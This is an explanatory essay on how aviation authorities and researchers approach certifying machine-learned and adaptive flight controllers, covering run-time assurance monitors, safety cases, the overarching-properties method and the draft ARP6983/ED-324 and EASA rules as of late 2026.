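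### NASA's trial on an electric aircraft

*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) compares run time assurance with conventional development assurance on a hypothetical aircraft. NASA and the FAA jointly funded the study. The aircraft was an electric air taxi with many small motors, based on a concept from Uber's air-taxi team, and the comparison centred on its automatic landing function.

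Both routes begin with a list of the aircraft's functions and the hazards of losing each one, but they differ in how the engineers write requirements. On the conventional route, the engineers develop the landing software as an ordinary certified function. On the other, they divide the software into an untrusted landing algorithm and a trusted path, and have to define the boundary at which the trusted path takes over.

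Much of the added work went into defining that boundary. A rotorcraft that descends too steeply can sink into its own downwash and lose lift, a condition called the vortex ring state. The team approximated the limits of this condition with an ellipsoid in velocity space and calculated the states from which the trusted controller could reach a chosen target within two seconds. They then worked backwards to find the region where the untrusted algorithm may stay in control.

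The study demonstrates that engineers can carry run-time assurance through the same stages as a conventional project, from hazard assessment to software allocation. It can't show that an authority would approve the result, or that the boundary would hold on a real aircraft in gusty air.

### A safety case for switching learning on

DO-178 specifies what evidence developers should produce but leaves the argument from that evidence to safety largely unstated. A safety case states the claims, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* proposes using safety cases for controllers whose requirements are deliberately incomplete. The assessor would examine the specific hazards that adaptation introduces and how the design addresses each one, instead of asking whether the neural network is "correct". Applicants could propose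 this approach under existing procedure, which lets them suggest their own means of compliance.

Rushby also considers the reverse of Simplex, in which an adaptive controller is meant to take over only when the aircraft is already damaged or out of control. An authority might be fairly relaxed about such a controller, because the aircraft would probably be lost without it. It should worry far more about the mechanism that switches the controller on, because switching it on in a healthy aircraft could cause an accident.

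The safety case itself can supply the trigger. In logical form, a piece of it reads

$$A_1, \dots, A_n,\ S \ \vdash\ C$$

which means that if the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ hold, the design $S$ satisfies the safety claim $C$. An automated prover refuses to accept the step until somebody has written down every assumption it needs. A monitor can then check those assumptions in flight. For a conventional autopilot, one might be that the ailerons still produce at least 80 per cent of their normal roll response. While all the assumptions hold, the proof covers the conventional autopilot and there is no reason to switch. Once the wing has gone, the proof no longer applies, and the adaptive controller has a justification for taking over.

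This is the closest thing in the field to an approval argument for the Aberdeen jet. Its weakness is that a broken assumption shows only that the proof no longer applies, and the conventional autopilot may still be flying perfectly well at 79 per cent. Overly cautious assumptions would therefore switch a healthy aircraft to an unproven controller.

Rushby acknowledges that any long safety case can read well and still contain a flaw, whereas a checklist built on decades of experience at least guarantees a minimum of quality. Rushby proposes letting software check the logic so that experts can spend their time judging whether the premises are believable. The National Academies add that a safety case succeeds only if the system operates in surroundings similar to those its designers considered, a condition that matters a great deal for learned components.

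### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are considering another alternative to DO-178, called the overarching properties. Under this approach, a product is acceptable if its developer can show three properties. Intent means the defined behaviour is what people want. Correctness means the product behaves as defined in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything in the product beyond the definition does no unacceptable harm.

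In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a neural network. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, photograph the runway after touchdown. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot uses these estimates to steer. The NASA taxiing network that failed in afternoon shadows did much the same job.

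For this system, intent might be a requirement to stay within a few metres of the centre line. Correctness would require the network's estimates to be accurate enough in every listed kind of light and weather. Innocuity is harder to establish, because a network with millions of weights has many behaviours that no requirement calls for, such as following a stripe of fresh tar. The developers address this partly at system level, by placing a requirement on the flight management system that receives the network's output.

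An earlier trial used a level D function, whose failure would be minor. This one assumes level A "for the purpose of research". The team chose this trial's function from four candidates, using a scoring scheme that weighted AI complexity and publishability at 9 each, safety criticality at 1 and the maturity of existing verification evidence at 0. That is reasonable for testing a form of argument, but it means the report is far from a certification of the network. The FAA funded the work, and the report states that it is not FAA policy. Its arguments cover networks trained by supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the team suggests they might extend to other techniques.

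### Where the rules stood in late 2026

SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides about the seventh draft, explains that engineers can't read a trained model's design or trace its parts back to requirements, so the standard requires evidence about the data and the learning process.

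The first issue will cover only supervised learning that finishes before delivery, and only up to level C. The slides rule out online learning to limit risk, and treat a delivered model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or neither. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft ahead of a meeting on 7 December 2026, with a target of 31 December. The group plans a June 2027 study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

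Even with the cap at level C, a frozen network could in principle help to fly an airliner if an independent level A monitor checked it. Under ARP4754A, a level C part may contribute to a catastrophic failure if an independent level A part would also have to fail. Whether authorities would accept this arrangement depends on the final text, and the slides also mention limits on how developers may integrate a model into a system.

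The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along with rulemaking, having published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and models built by supervised or unsupervised learning. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular branches of aviation.

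In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a draft of its latest concept paper, which is guidance, not a rule. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", including operations with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August.

Reinforcement learning does not have to happen in flight. The formation-flying network in Have Leash was to learn by trial and error in a simulator, whereas the Cessna's controller learned in the air. In its summary of the concept paper, EASA does not say that the paper covers learning in flight.

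The US FAA's roadmap for AI separates "learned AI", which has finished learning, from "learning AI", which keeps learning in service, and has a section on assuring learned AI. The agency prefers to proceed in small steps and to use industry standards where it can. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft policies on any subject on 28 September 2026, though drafts may exist inside the agency.

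| Document | Status in late 2026 | Learning in flight |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Active standard | Included, behind a monitor |
| Rushby's safety case | Research proposal | Included |
| Overarching-properties report | Research, not policy | Supervised learning only |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Excluded |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Not in the announced scope |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning, with no stated provision for learning in service |
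| FAA roadmap | Published plan | Named as a separate category; assurance section covers learned AI |

### Whether bounding a black box is enough

Supporters of run-time assurance see it as an existing route to approval. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that it lets aircraft carry useful functions, some of them safety-enhancing, that cost or missing documents would otherwise permanently exclude. A developer could even use a car-industry component whose source code is unavailable. One practitioner quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues more broadly that engineers should judge a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents US manufacturers, wants regulators to build on existing frameworks and begin with lower-risk uses.

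EASA (2026) takes the opposing position, that the authority also needs to see inside the learned component. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, it argues that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it. It therefore expects developers to show how they chose and labelled the data, how well the model performs on new inputs, and how they will detect drift in its performance.

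The arithmetic in the previous section is the best support for this side. With evidence that the controller became hazardous only once in 10,000 hours, the monitor in that example bounded the accident rate at one in 10 million hours. If the controller is a black box and the assessor must assume one hazard an hour, the same monitor bounds the rate at one in 1,000 hours. For comparison, the National Academies put the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, so a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

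The two positions overlap. EASA wants the assurance effort to match both the risk and how much people rely on the AI. It accepts that an AI tool used on the ground may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, which amounts to an acceptance check. From the other side, Nagarajan and colleagues point to earlier work on light-aircraft autopilots in which the primary controller was not a complete black box, so developers could claim partial credit for whatever assurance it already had. AIAA's 2025 recommendations include research on making machine learning itself safer and more reliable, and the white paper advises designers to weigh its benefits against the difficulty of verifying it.

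Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) overstate the case in *GURU* when they write that aviation guidance "now requires" an independent check on a learned component. F3269 is a voluntary standard, EASA's texts are still proposals, and the slides on ARP6983 are mostly about how to train a model properly. They concede elsewhere in the paper that the documents are "not one certification regime", and their company sells a system with such a check.

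The developer of a frozen network can offer both kinds of evidence, and an authority would be right to want both for a function whose failure could kill people. The emerging rules on data and training are written for models that have stopped changing, so the developer of a controller that learns in flight has little to offer except the monitor, the fallback and an argument about hazards.
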